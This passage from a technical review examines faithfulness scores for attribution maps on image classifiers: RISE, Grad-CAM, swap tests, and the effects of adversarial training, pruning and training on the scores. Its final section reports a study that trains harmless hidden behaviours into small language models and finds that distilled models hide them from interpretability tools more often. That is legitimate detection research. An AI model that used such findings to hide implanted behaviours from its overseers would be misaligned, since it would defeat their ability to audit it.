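By this measure, RISE did no better than chance on DenseNet121 and hardly better on ResNet18. Jia and colleagues suggest that the pretrained networks represent images too differently for RISE to even out their scores. The task may be a more direct cause, because a photograph with black holes in it could easily look damaged, and the model would then keep answering "defective" whatever the evaluator removed. DenseNet121's insertion score of 0.937 supports this explanation. Insertion starts from a completely black image, and the average could hardly be so high unless the network called mostly black images defective. If so, RISE would get nearly the same output for every mask, and its map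 would be mostly noise.

Finer masks didn't improve ViT-Tiny's RISE score, which was 0.656 with an 8 by 8 grid on all 200 images, and 0.989 with 16 by 16 and 0.914 with 32 by 32 on 50 images. But a finer grid spreads the same effect over more cells, so it needs more masks to rank them equally reliably, and Jia and colleagues didn't vary the number of masks.

RISE worked on all four models for one dataset but on only some of them for the other, so the two datasets don't really contradict each other about where the gap lies. Running the same procedure on every model doesn't guarantee that it works equally well on each.

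### Black-box methods and methods that read the model's internals

RISE still has an advantage for comparisons between models. It depends only on the function the network computes, so nobody has to decide which layer of a transformer corresponds to which layer of a ResNet. But it requires a lot of computation. Explaining 198 wafer maps on four models took about 3.2 million model calls, and explaining ImageNet's 50,000 validation images with the same settings would take 200 million for each model.

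Methods that read a model's internals are far faster. Schinagl and colleagues timed several methods on ViT-B/16, a vision transformer with patches 16 pixels wide. Grad-CAM took 0.014 seconds per image, or about 12 minutes for 50,000 images. Integrated Gradients took 0.25 seconds per image, or about three and a half hours for the same number. MDA, which searches for a good removal order separately for each image, took 13.6 seconds per image, or about eight days.

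When a study compares architectures or training procedures, differences between seeds limit its precision, so a few hundred images per trained model are usually enough. The compute RISE needs is manageable at that scale. Integrated Gradients is a reasonable second method because, like RISE, it doesn't require choosing a layer.

Cheap methods carry a risk that the same tests make visible. Schinagl and colleagues also scored ViT-B/32, which has patches 32 pixels wide. The scores below are insertion minus deletion, averaged over black, gray and blurred fills:

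| Method | ViT-B/16 | ViT-B/32 |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.212 | 0.296 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.369 | 0.365 |
| TIS (removes sets of patches) | 0.496 | 0.439 |
| MDA | 0.456 | 0.397 |
| Schinagl and colleagues' trained explainer | 0.473 | 0.418 |

Eight of the nine methods tested give ViT-B/16 the better faithfulness score, though Integrated Gradients does so only barely. Grad-CAM gives ViT-B/32 the better score with each of the three fills, so a comparison using only Grad-CAM would reverse the ranking. A difference in the models' output scale can't explain this disagreement, because it would affect every method's score in the same direction.

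The ranking of ConvNeXt Small, a convolutional network, also depends on the method. It scores 0.352 under Grad-CAM, clearly ahead of both transformers, but 0.417 under the trained explainer, where it is nearly tied with ViT-B/32 for last place.

### Scoring one model's map on another model

A swap test can help show whether a map describes its own model or just the image. The evaluator computes maps for two models on the same images, scores both sets of maps on both models, and measures how much higher each model's own maps score than the other model's. If the other model's maps score just as well, the score doesn't show that the method has captured anything specific to the model.

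Schinagl and colleagues published the numbers for such a test in April 2026, although their aim was to find out whether an explainer trained for one network could be reused on another. Higher is better:

| Maps made for | MDA, scored on ViT-B/16 | MDA, scored on ViT-B/32 | Trained explainer, scored on ViT-B/16 | Trained explainer, scored on ViT-B/32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 0.624 | 0.612 | 0.715 | 0.683 |
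| ViT-B/32 | 0.473 | 0.708 | 0.650 | 0.723 |

Each model does best with its own attribution maps, so both methods capture something specific to the model. Using another model's maps lowers the score by 0.04 to 0.15.

The table also separates the effect of the model from the effect of its maps, which an ordinary comparison between models combines. Under MDA, ViT-B/32 scores 0.084 higher than ViT-B/16 when each uses its own maps (0.708 against 0.624). Averaged over both sets of maps, ViT-B/32 scores 0.112 higher, but averaged over both models, the maps made for it score 0.028 lower. The lead is the sum of these two effects, so it comes from how ViT-B/32 responds to removals, and its maps, if anything, reduce it. The trained explainer shows the same pattern on a smaller scale, with a lead of 0.008 made up of 0.021 from the model and −0.013 from the maps.

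These scores put ViT-B/32 ahead, whereas the earlier table had ViT-B/16 ahead under the same two methods. The swap results appear to follow MDA's protocol, which selects images that the model classifies with high confidence and uses blur for insertion but black for deletion. With two different fills, a random order no longer scores zero, so the ratio of 0.473 to 0.624 does not mean that a borrowed map keeps 76% of its value. Under that protocol, plain Grad-CAM scores 0.496 on ViT-B/16, more than the borrowed MDA maps. A swap test should therefore include random orders.

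Borrowed maps that do well aren't necessarily a bad sign either, because two networks trained on the same photographs may rely on the same parts of them. The test is more informative if the models are known to differ, as in another experiment by Schinagl and colleagues. They fine-tuned ViT-B/16 on images in which every pair of sunglasses came with a small white circle, until the network recognized all sunglasses that had the circle. The explainer trained on the original network at first highlighted the usual features of sunglasses. After a few steps of adjustment using gradients from the altered network, the explainer's maps moved towards the circle. Schinagl and colleagues show this only in example images, but the same setup could give a score, since a faithful method should rank the circle high for the altered network and low for the original.

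### When a ranking of models generalizes

In the earlier notation, $G(f,A)$ is the gain over random of method $A$ on model $f$. For two models and two methods,

$$[G(f_1,A)-G(f_2,A)]-[G(f_1,B)-G(f_2,B)] = [G(f_1,A)-G(f_1,B)]-[G(f_2,A)-G(f_2,B)].$$

The left side is how much the gap between the models depends on the method, and the right side is how much the gap between the methods depends on the model. Because the two are equal, every study that finds one has also found the other. Duan and colleagues found that the gap between methods depends a lot on the model, even among convolutional networks alone. On ImageNet, for example, layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the output score backwards through the layers, came last of eight methods on Inception-v4 but did much better on ResNet-18 and VGG-19.

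The ranking of the models can stay the same even when the best method differs between them. Suppose methods $A$ and $B$ have gains of 0.5 and 0.4 on one model, and 0.2 and 0.3 on another. Method $A$ is better on the first model and $B$ is better on the second, but the first model is ahead under both. Whether the ranking holds across methods depends on how large the gap between the models is compared with its variation across methods, which can't be measured with only one method.

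Adding closely related methods to the comparison doesn't show whether one method suits every architecture either. *Two Black Boxes, One Solver* (2026) tests six variants of neural networks that plan delivery routes. It measures how often a decision changes after the most important stop is perturbed. Averaged over the variants, vanilla gradients, Integrated Gradients and the related method DeepLIFT scored within 0.02 of each other, although they highlighted different types of features.

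Zhou, Huang and Li (2026), writing about genomics in *Position*, recommend using at least three methods of different kinds, such as one based on gradients, one on perturbations and one on attention, along with a random baseline and a measure of how far the methods agree. They found that 86% of 3,575 papers in the field used a single method. In their own tests on three DNA models, the average rank correlation between maps was below 0.4 for every pair of methods. The models had to predict binding sites for five proteins, and for two of these, one model's deletion scores were close to 1 under every method, so no method had found what that model relied on. Ranking the models on those two tasks would have been meaningless even if all the methods had agreed on the order.

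Agreement among three attribution methods is weak evidence for ranking one model above another. If each method ranked two models by coin toss, all three would agree a quarter of the time. Six independent methods would lower that to about 3%, but there aren't six independent kinds that run on every architecture. Attention methods can't be used if one of the models is convolutional. The remaining kinds use gradients, activations (as in Grad-CAM) or perturbations, and these overlap because Grad-CAM also uses gradients.

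A claim that one architecture is more faithfully explained in general should therefore rest on more than the number of methods that favor it. The gap should have the same sign under all three kinds of method, and each method should clearly beat random orders on both models. The gap should also be larger than the differences between seeds and hold with a second fill value and on a second dataset. The ranking in the wafer study does not hold with a second fill value or on a second dataset. The IDSDS ranking of VGG-16, ResNet-50 and ViT-B/16 holds across most of the methods tested but changes on FunnyBirds.

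If the methods disagree, the evaluator can still rank model-method pairs. ViT-Tiny with rollout was the best of Jia and colleagues' four pairs on wafer maps with zero fill, but their results don't show that ViT-Tiny is the easiest of the four models to explain.

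## Whether training choices make models more faithfully explained

Comparing two networks with the same architecture avoids most of the trouble of matching a method across architectures. Grad-CAM can use the same layer and grid on both, and RISE can use the same masks. Even if the networks differ only in their training, a better score for one does not necessarily mean that training made its maps more faithful. Training also changes a network's accuracy, its confidence and its response to damaged images, and any of these can change the scores without changing how faithful the maps are.

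### Adversarial training

Adversarial training, or training on deliberately misleading images, makes a network harder to fool. The network's gradient maps also look cleaner, tracing the object, while an ordinary network's maps are speckled. In 2022, Nourelahi and colleagues tested whether attribution methods also explain these networks better. They ran nine methods on the five pairs of ordinary and adversarially trained ImageNet networks described earlier, and on two ResNet-50s trained with AdvProp, which uses both ordinary and misleading images.

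They conclude that adversarial training helps gradient-based methods but not Grad-CAM or methods that perturb the input. This result comes from two localization tests, which compare maps against hand-drawn boxes, so it is evidence about plausibility. By contrast, the adversarially trained networks had better deletion scores and worse insertion scores under every kind of method.

Deletion and insertion used the same gray fill, so insertion minus deletion is again zero on average for a random order. For the four ResNet-50s, averaged over eight methods, the published scores give:

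| Training images | Accuracy (%) | Confidence | Insertion | Deletion | Insertion minus deletion | Same, divided by confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 76.2 | 0.89 | 0.727 | 0.108 | 0.619 | 0.70 |
| Both, one-step attack | 77.3 | 0.91 | 0.778 | 0.112 | 0.666 | 0.73 |
| Both, five-step attack | 77.0 | 0.90 | 0.796 | 0.121 | 0.675 | 0.75 |
| Adversarial only | 56.3 | 0.56 | 0.496 | 0.057 | 0.439 | 0.78 |

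The network trained only on adversarial images ranks last by the difference, but first when the difference is divided by confidence. The same reversal between ordinary and adversarial training occurs for all five architectures. On MobileNet, for example, the ordinary network scores higher before the division (0.53 to 0.30) and lower after it (0.60 to 0.74). Dividing by confidence is a crude correction, as the temperature example showed, and the ranking depends heavily on it, so these results are weak evidence that adversarial training makes models either more or less faithfully explained.

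The AdvProp rows are more informative. These two networks match the ordinary one in accuracy and confidence and lead it in the last two columns. Their deletion scores are slightly worse, as expected if they recognize partial images better, since that raises both curves. The selection of images can't explain their lead either, because Nourelahi and colleagues chose images that the ordinary and adversarially trained networks both classified correctly, without requiring the same of the AdvProp networks. Still, there is only one trained network per recipe, and a lead of about 0.05 could shrink or vanish with other seeds.

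The method settings also differed between networks, because Nourelahi and colleagues tuned the perturbation-based methods separately for each one. RISE, for example, used a 7 by 7 mask grid on the ordinary ResNet-50 and a 4 by 4 grid on the adversarially trained one. Separate tuning is defensible if the aim is to give every network its best map, but it means the study compares tuned pairs of network and method.

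### Unequal accuracy

Adversarial training lowered accuracy by 11 to 21 percentage points, depending on the architecture. If an evaluator tracks the probability of the correct label, that probability starts low for each misclassified image, which produces a good deletion score and a bad insertion score regardless of the attribution map. Tracking each network's own prediction avoids this, but then the explained classes often differ between networks.

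Scoring only the images that both networks classify correctly solves both problems, but it doesn't equalize confidence, as the table shows for such images. This restriction also makes the sample easier. Averaged over ten networks, Grad-CAM's insertion score was 0.57 on images they all classified correctly and 0.33 on random ones.

An easier sample can even reverse a result. Suppose there are 100 test images, and a robust network's maps beat an ordinary network's on the easy ones but lose on the hard ones:

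| Images | Number | Robust network's lead | Number both classify correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 50 | +0.05 | 48 |
| Hard | 50 | −0.10 | 8 |

Over all 100 images, the robust network trails by 0.025. Over the 56 that both networks classify correctly, it leads by 0.029, because only eight hard images are left. The evaluator could weight those eight so that hard images again count for half of the average. This gives the right answer if the eight are typical of hard images, but they may not be, since even the weaker network classified them correctly.

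Nourelahi and colleagues found no significant difference in localization between ordinary and adversarially trained networks under perturbation-based methods when they used images that the networks all classified correctly. On randomly chosen images, the ordinary networks localized better.

The selection also affects comparisons between architectures, because each architecture had its own set of images. AlexNet's images had to be classified correctly by an adversarially trained AlexNet with 40% accuracy, and DenseNet's by a network with 66% accuracy, so AlexNet's images were probably easier. Nourelahi and colleagues recommend ResNet-50 as the best architecture on average, but it also ranked first on random images, so the selection doesn't seem to explain that result.

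Another approach is to match the networks' overall accuracy. An evaluator could stop ordinary training early, when the network reaches 56%, and compare it with the finished robust network, but nobody would deploy the half-trained network. Matching accuracy can also remove part of the overall effect of adversarial training from the comparison. For example, adversarial training might make a network ignore fine textures, which could both lower its accuracy and make its maps more faithful.

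It seems better to train models with each procedure at several strengths and plot their faithfulness scores against accuracy. If one procedure's curve is higher at every accuracy both procedures reach, accuracy doesn't explain the difference in scores. Training recipes that leave accuracy unchanged, like AdvProp, are even more convenient.

### Adding the map to the image

Nielsen and colleagues asked the same question about robustness to noise, running six gradient-based methods on each of the ordinary, noise-trained and Bayesian networks described earlier. On CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs, the ordinary network was at least 14 points more accurate than the other two. The published rankings of the six methods by deletion and by insertion were nearly opposite on every network, with correlations of −0.83, −0.89 and −0.71. On the ordinary network, Grad-CAM was the only method that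 did worse than random on deletion and the only one that did better than random on insertion.

These are rankings of methods, so they don't directly show that the two scores disagree about the networks. But if a method beats random under only one score, network comparisons made with it will be hard to interpret.

Nielsen and colleagues blame the replaced pixels and propose EvalAttAI, a test that removes nothing. It adds a scaled-down copy of the attribution map to the image, over and over, and records how fast accuracy falls:

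$$x_{t+1} = x_t + \varepsilon a, \qquad \varepsilon = 0.1$$

Here $a$ is the map. A faster fall counts as greater faithfulness because it means the map concentrated the changes on pixels that matter.

The plus sign is a problem. Nielsen and colleagues describe the gradient methods as taking the gradient of the class score. If $s(x)$ is that score and $g$ is its gradient, then for a small step

$$s(x + \varepsilon g) \approx s(x) + \varepsilon\lVert g\rVert^2,$$

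so adding the vanilla gradient makes the model *more* sure of the class. To lower the score, one has to subtract the map. Yet accuracy fell in the experiments. Perhaps the maps came from the gradient of the training loss, which points the other way. Perhaps they had lost their signs, in which case adding them brightens the sensitive pixels and could push the score up or down. Or the steps may have been too large for the approximation.

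The results would fit a sign mix-up. Nielsen and colleagues wrote their own code for vanilla gradient and SmoothGrad, the only two methods that consistently beat random noise, and used a standard library for the other four. If their code used the loss gradient and the library used the class score, the formula would lower accuracy for their two methods and tend to raise it for the library's four. This is a guess, but it is worth checking before relying on the ranking.

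Even with the sign corrected, the test favors gradients by construction. Subtracting the gradient from an image lowers the score more than any other small change of the same size, so vanilla gradient is the best possible map near the original image, much as an order found by search is the best possible order for AOPC. Small changes can also miss what a model depends on, as in the one-variable network used to introduce Integrated Gradients.

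The test also penalizes robustness. Suppose two linear classifiers both have a margin of 4 on an image, and their gradients have lengths 2 and 1. Both gradient maps are exactly right. Rescaling the maps to length 1 and subtracting them in steps of 0.1 changes the first classifier's prediction after 20 steps and the second's after 40. The number of steps measures the distance to the decision boundary, which is close to the definition of robustness. Nielsen and colleagues don't mention rescaling, and without it the gap is wider, at 10 steps against 40. Without rescaling, temperature also affects the result, although the test only records accuracy. Doubling the temperature halves both the margin and the map, so the prediction takes twice as many steps to change.

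Another bias has the opposite effect. Nielsen and colleagues divide each accuracy curve by the curve for random noise. A network trained on noisy images should lose less accuracy under random noise, which makes the denominator larger and the explanations look more faithful. It isn't clear which bias is stronger.

The robust networks showed no general advantage, but the Bayesian network consistently did best with vanilla gradient. If the maps did lower the class score, the Bayesian network lost accuracy fastest when pushed along its own gradient. That result could equally count as a weakness against attacks.

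The null result is somewhat more convincing because the experiment included three sets of medical images on which the ordinary and noise-trained networks were almost equally accurate (85% and 86%, 73% and 73%, 92% and 93%). On those sets, a difference in accuracy can't have hidden a large benefit of noise training, though biases in the test could have.

### Pruning

Pruning deletes weights from a network, usually to make it smaller and faster. Suwal, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Smaller is Better*, suggest that it also makes explanations more faithful, because a network with fewer connections has to rely on the features that matter most. They compared ordinary, adversarially trained and pruned networks on two traffic-sign datasets, LISA from the US and GTSRB from Germany, using vanilla gradients, Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad. To prune the networks, they removed only 10% to 20% of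 the weights, before or after training.

Suwal and colleagues test faithfulness with ROAD, which removes the top-ranked pixels first and fills the gaps with noisy estimates based on the surrounding pixels. ROAD tracks accuracy, so the model's confidence doesn't directly affect the result, and the fill alters the image less abruptly than black squares would. On LISA, accuracy fell faster for nearly all the pruned VGG-16 networks than for the ordinary one. Accuracy barely changed for a ResNet-18 with ordinary training, and the researchers conclude that its maps are unfaithful.

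A flat curve could also mean that the network still recognizes the sign after its pixels have been replaced with good estimates. A steep curve could mean that pruning has made the network worse at coping with any damage. Removing pixels in random order would separate these explanations, but the published curves don't include this test. If a pruned network loses accuracy just as fast when pixels are removed at random, its steep curve is not evidence that its maps are faithful.

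Differences in accuracy are a smaller concern. The ordinary VGG-16 classified 97.6% of LISA signs correctly and the pruned versions 91.3% to 95.4%, so the pruned curves start a little lower. The adversarially trained ResNet-18 was only 84.2% accurate, which makes its curve harder to compare with the others. Some pruned networks also had 50 extra rounds of training, but those without them showed the same advantage on LISA, so extra training isn't the cause.

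The proposed mechanism, that pruning forces networks to use fewer features, has less support than the result. If it were correct, attributions should become more concentrated after pruning. But pruning changed their Gini index by between −0.25 and 0.03, and mostly by about zero, on a scale from 0 for evenly spread attributions to 1 for a single important pixel. The network with the most spread-out maps also had one of the steepest curves under SmoothGrad. Suwal and colleagues point instead to maps that outline the pedestrian on a sign more clearly, but a clearer outline makes a map more plausible without showing that it is more faithful.

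The paper also states that pruning helps consistently, but on GTSRB the curves of the ordinary and pruned networks overlap. The advantage appears on only one of the two datasets, and without repeated training runs, it is unclear how much of it is due to chance.

### Ninety checkpoints

Another way to study the effect of accuracy is to compare checkpoints from a single training run. In *How a Model's Architecture and Performance Influences Explainability* (2026), Göller, Amjad and colleagues trained VGG16, ResNet50 and ConvNeXt-Tiny from scratch on each of three 80-class subsets of ImageNet. They saved ten checkpoints from each run, with accuracies between about 10% and 80%, for a total of 90 models.

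They explained each model with Grad-CAM and with CRAFT, which explains a network in terms of concepts instead of pixels. CRAFT breaks the activations after the last convolutional layer into recurring patterns, such as a texture or an animal's ear, and estimates how much each pattern affects the output. An evaluator can then delete concepts in order of importance, as with pixels.

Göller and colleagues measured Grad-CAM's faithfulness as the correlation between attributions and changes in output. This correlation showed no consistent trend with accuracy on any architecture, and neither did CRAFT's version of it. They also scored CRAFT by the area over the curve as the top concepts are removed, both without retraining and with retraining after each removal, as in ROAR. Both area scores increased with accuracy for ResNet50 and ConvNeXt but stayed low for VGG16. They conclude that the more complex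 architectures have more faithful explanations and improve as they train.

The area would be expected to rise partly because later checkpoints have more probability to lose. A checkpoint that gives the target class a probability of 0.2 can lose at most 0.2, while a later one that gives it 0.8 can lose up to four times as much. Similarly, with retraining, a network with 10% accuracy can lose at most 10 points. Unless the evaluator rescales the curves, the area will tend to grow during training even if the ranking of the concepts doesn't improve. But VGG16 also became more accurate and its area hardly changed, so scale can't be the whole explanation.

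The 90 models also aren't all independent, because they are checkpoints from only nine training runs, three per architecture, each on different classes. The checkpoints make it possible to compare architectures at equal accuracy, but this may pair a VGG16 from late in training with a ResNet50 from early in training.

The low scores for VGG16 appear to contradict IDSDS, where VGG-16 came out ahead of ResNet-50. Several differences between the studies could produce this.

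The most likely explanation is the difference in what the evaluators remove. In the standard VGG16, three fully connected layers follow the last convolutional layer. ResNet50 averages each activation grid and applies one linear layer, and ConvNeXt does nearly the same. Deleting a concept from ResNet50's activations therefore changes each logit by a fixed amount, regardless of which other concepts remain. In VGG16, the effect depends on where the concept occurs and which others are present, so separate importance scores for each concept describe it less well. CRAFT's scores may therefore reflect how simple the end of the network is. IDSDS instead deletes parts of the image, so the effects pass through every layer in both architectures.

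The scores also measure different things, so a network can easily do well on one and badly on the other. IDSDS uses only the order of the drops, which is probably more stable on VGG-16 because that network depends more on single patches. An area score depends on how far the output falls in total as concepts are removed one after another.

Finally, the models' training differed. The IDSDS study used models trained on all 1,000 ImageNet classes and then trained further on images with a missing patch. Göller and colleagues used models trained on 80 classes, with no training on such images.

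So both results can be right. They don't conflict for Grad-CAM, since the evidence against VGG16 comes only from CRAFT. Computing IDSDS and the concept scores on the same checkpoints would show whether the disagreement comes from the models or from the tests. The same applies to the effect of accuracy, where Hesse and colleagues found lower scores for more accurate designs, while here more accurate checkpoints of one design sometimes score higher.

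### Training on the scores

One can also train a model directly for faithfulness. Plumb, Al-Shedivat and colleagues (2020) added terms to the training objective that reward a model for explanations with high fidelity and stability. Yoshikawa and Iwata (2023), in *Explanation-based Training with Differentiable Insertion/Deletion Metric-aware Regularizers*, did the same with insertion and deletion scores.

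The scores depend on a sorted list of pixels, and a small change in an attribution usually leaves the list as it was, so there is no gradient to follow. Yoshikawa and Iwata therefore replace the hard cut between kept and removed pixels with a smooth one, so that pixels near the cut are blended with the fill value. They then add two terms to the usual loss:

$$-\frac{1}{S}\sum_{s=1}^{S}\log p(x^{+}_{s}) \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{1}{S}\sum_{s=1}^{S}\log\frac{p(x^{-}_{s})}{p(x)}$$

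Here $p$ is the probability of the correct class, $x^{+}_{s}$ shows only the $s$ top-ranked pixels, and $x^{-}_{s}$ shows everything else. The first term is small if the model recognizes the image from its top pixels, and the second is small if the model can't recognize it without them. $S$ covers the top 30% or 50% of the image.

They fine-tuned a ResNet-18 this way and computed Grad-CAM maps for 1,000 test images from CIFAR-10. Both scores improved on 57.8% of the images and both worsened on 6.9%. After ordinary fine-tuning, those figures were 34.6% and 11.1%. The trained network could keep about the same accuracy, so a difference in accuracy isn't the main concern.

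Training can make an explanation more faithful by changing the network to fit it. Suppose a network uses an entire photograph of a dog, but its map highlights only the head. Training now rewards the network for recognizing the dog from its head and for failing when the head is covered. If this works, the same map becomes correct. The explanation of the new network is more faithful, which benefits someone who deploys that network. But the training provides no information about the old network, and it makes the new one depend on a smaller part of the image, which could cause errors when something blocks the view.

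The network could also learn to respond to the fill value itself. Training and testing use the same kind of fill, so a network that lowers its output whenever the fill covers the middle of the image would get a better deletion score without relying on the dog any differently. The choice of settings and of when to stop training also depended on the two scores, measured on separate validation images. This is fair to all the procedures compared, but it makes the test scores less independent than they look.

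Yoshikawa and Iwata also tested their networks on sensitivity-n, a score they hadn't trained on. It is computed by masking four randomly chosen blocks of the image at a time and correlating the drop in output with the blocks' total attribution. Their networks improved on this score too, on both CIFAR-10 and STL-10. This is evidence against the narrowest kind of overfitting, because random blocks are not the ones removed during training. However, sensitivity-n still masks parts of the image, and the new networks had been trained on masked images. Testing a network fine-tuned on randomly masked images, without the two extra terms, would show how much of the improvement comes from exposure to masking alone.

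They argue that training on masked images puts their networks at a disadvantage, since a network that overreacts to missing pixels gets unfairly good scores. This is true of deletion, but on insertion overreacting worsens the score, as with model B in the earlier example. Better handling of partial images could therefore explain some of their networks' gain in insertion scores.

They also compared their ResNet-18 with an adversarially trained ResNet-50 that had 85.4% accuracy. With Grad-CAM, the ResNet-50's insertion score was only 0.282, far below the ResNet-18's, and its deletion score was no better. This comparison can't show that their training beats adversarial training, because the networks have different architectures and probably different confidences, and only one was trained on the test.

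More convincing checks would use a different fill value, random removal orders as a baseline, and an attribution method not used in training. If a network trained with Grad-CAM also had better Integrated Gradients maps than before, relative to random orders under a blurred fill, it would be reasonable to call the network easier to explain. An improvement only in Grad-CAM under the original fill would mean that training had fitted the network to the test.

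### How a behavior was trained in

*The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg et al., 2026) found that training strongly affected the results of a different kind of interpretability tool. The study did not use attribution maps or deletion and insertion scores, but it did keep the tools fixed and vary the training. It also had an advantage over the image studies because the researchers knew the right answer.

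Model organisms are language models that researchers give an odd behavior to test whether a tool can find it. Szablewski and colleagues used three behaviors: believing false facts about baking cakes, preferring Italian food, and bringing up submarines in military conversations. They trained each behavior into models using up to seven methods. Some models learned from example conversations, some from documents that hinted at the behavior, and some from pairs of better and worse answers, a technique called DPO. They made most of the models by giving finished models extra training, but in one variant they added the behavior during the original DPO stage. In total, they made 61 models based on two small language models, OLMo2-1B and Gemma 3 1B.

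They applied four tools. An activation oracle is a language model that answers questions about another model's internal activations. Steering means exaggerating the change in activations that training caused and examining the resulting text. The logit lens and the Jacobian lens translate activations into words.

A behavior that shows up more often is easier to find, so the researchers adjusted the training until the variants showed it about equally often when prompted, within 6 percentage points in nearly all cases. This serves the same purpose as matching image classifiers on accuracy. The tools' success still varied widely. Variants with the behavior worked into the original training were usually among the hardest to interpret. Otherwise, the ranking of training methods changed with the behavior, the tool and the base model. Mixing in unrelated text, which should have made the behavior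 harder to spot, lowered the oracle's accuracy in two of eight comparisons, raised it in two and made little difference in four.

The largest effect came from distillation, in which one model learns the behavior from another's answers. Oracles identified the behavior 41.1% of the time in directly trained models but 16.3% in distilled ones. The rate was 5.6% for models distilled from DPO-trained ones.

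Changing the order of the training data made little difference, which suggests that the gaps between training methods aren't just chance. But Szablewski and colleagues only had the resources to check this on the cake models, where the tools mostly failed and scores had little room to vary.

Models that behave the same can still differ in other respects. In the main tests, the tools compared each model with the version from before the training, so the task was easier when a training method left large traces in the activations. Without that earlier version, the oracles scored about the same on the Italian food models for every training method. Much of the variation in the main tests of these models may therefore reflect how conspicuous the training was more than how the finished model works. The matching was also selective, since the researchers left out the submarine models trained on documents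 because an investigator could often guess the behavior from ordinary output.

The same design would work for attribution maps. Researchers could teach several image classifiers the same shortcut, such as the white circle beside sunglasses, using a different training procedure for each, and adjust the training until all the classifiers relied on it equally often. If one attribution method highlighted the circle for some classifiers but not others, the difference would come from the training, and researchers could detect it without a deletion score.
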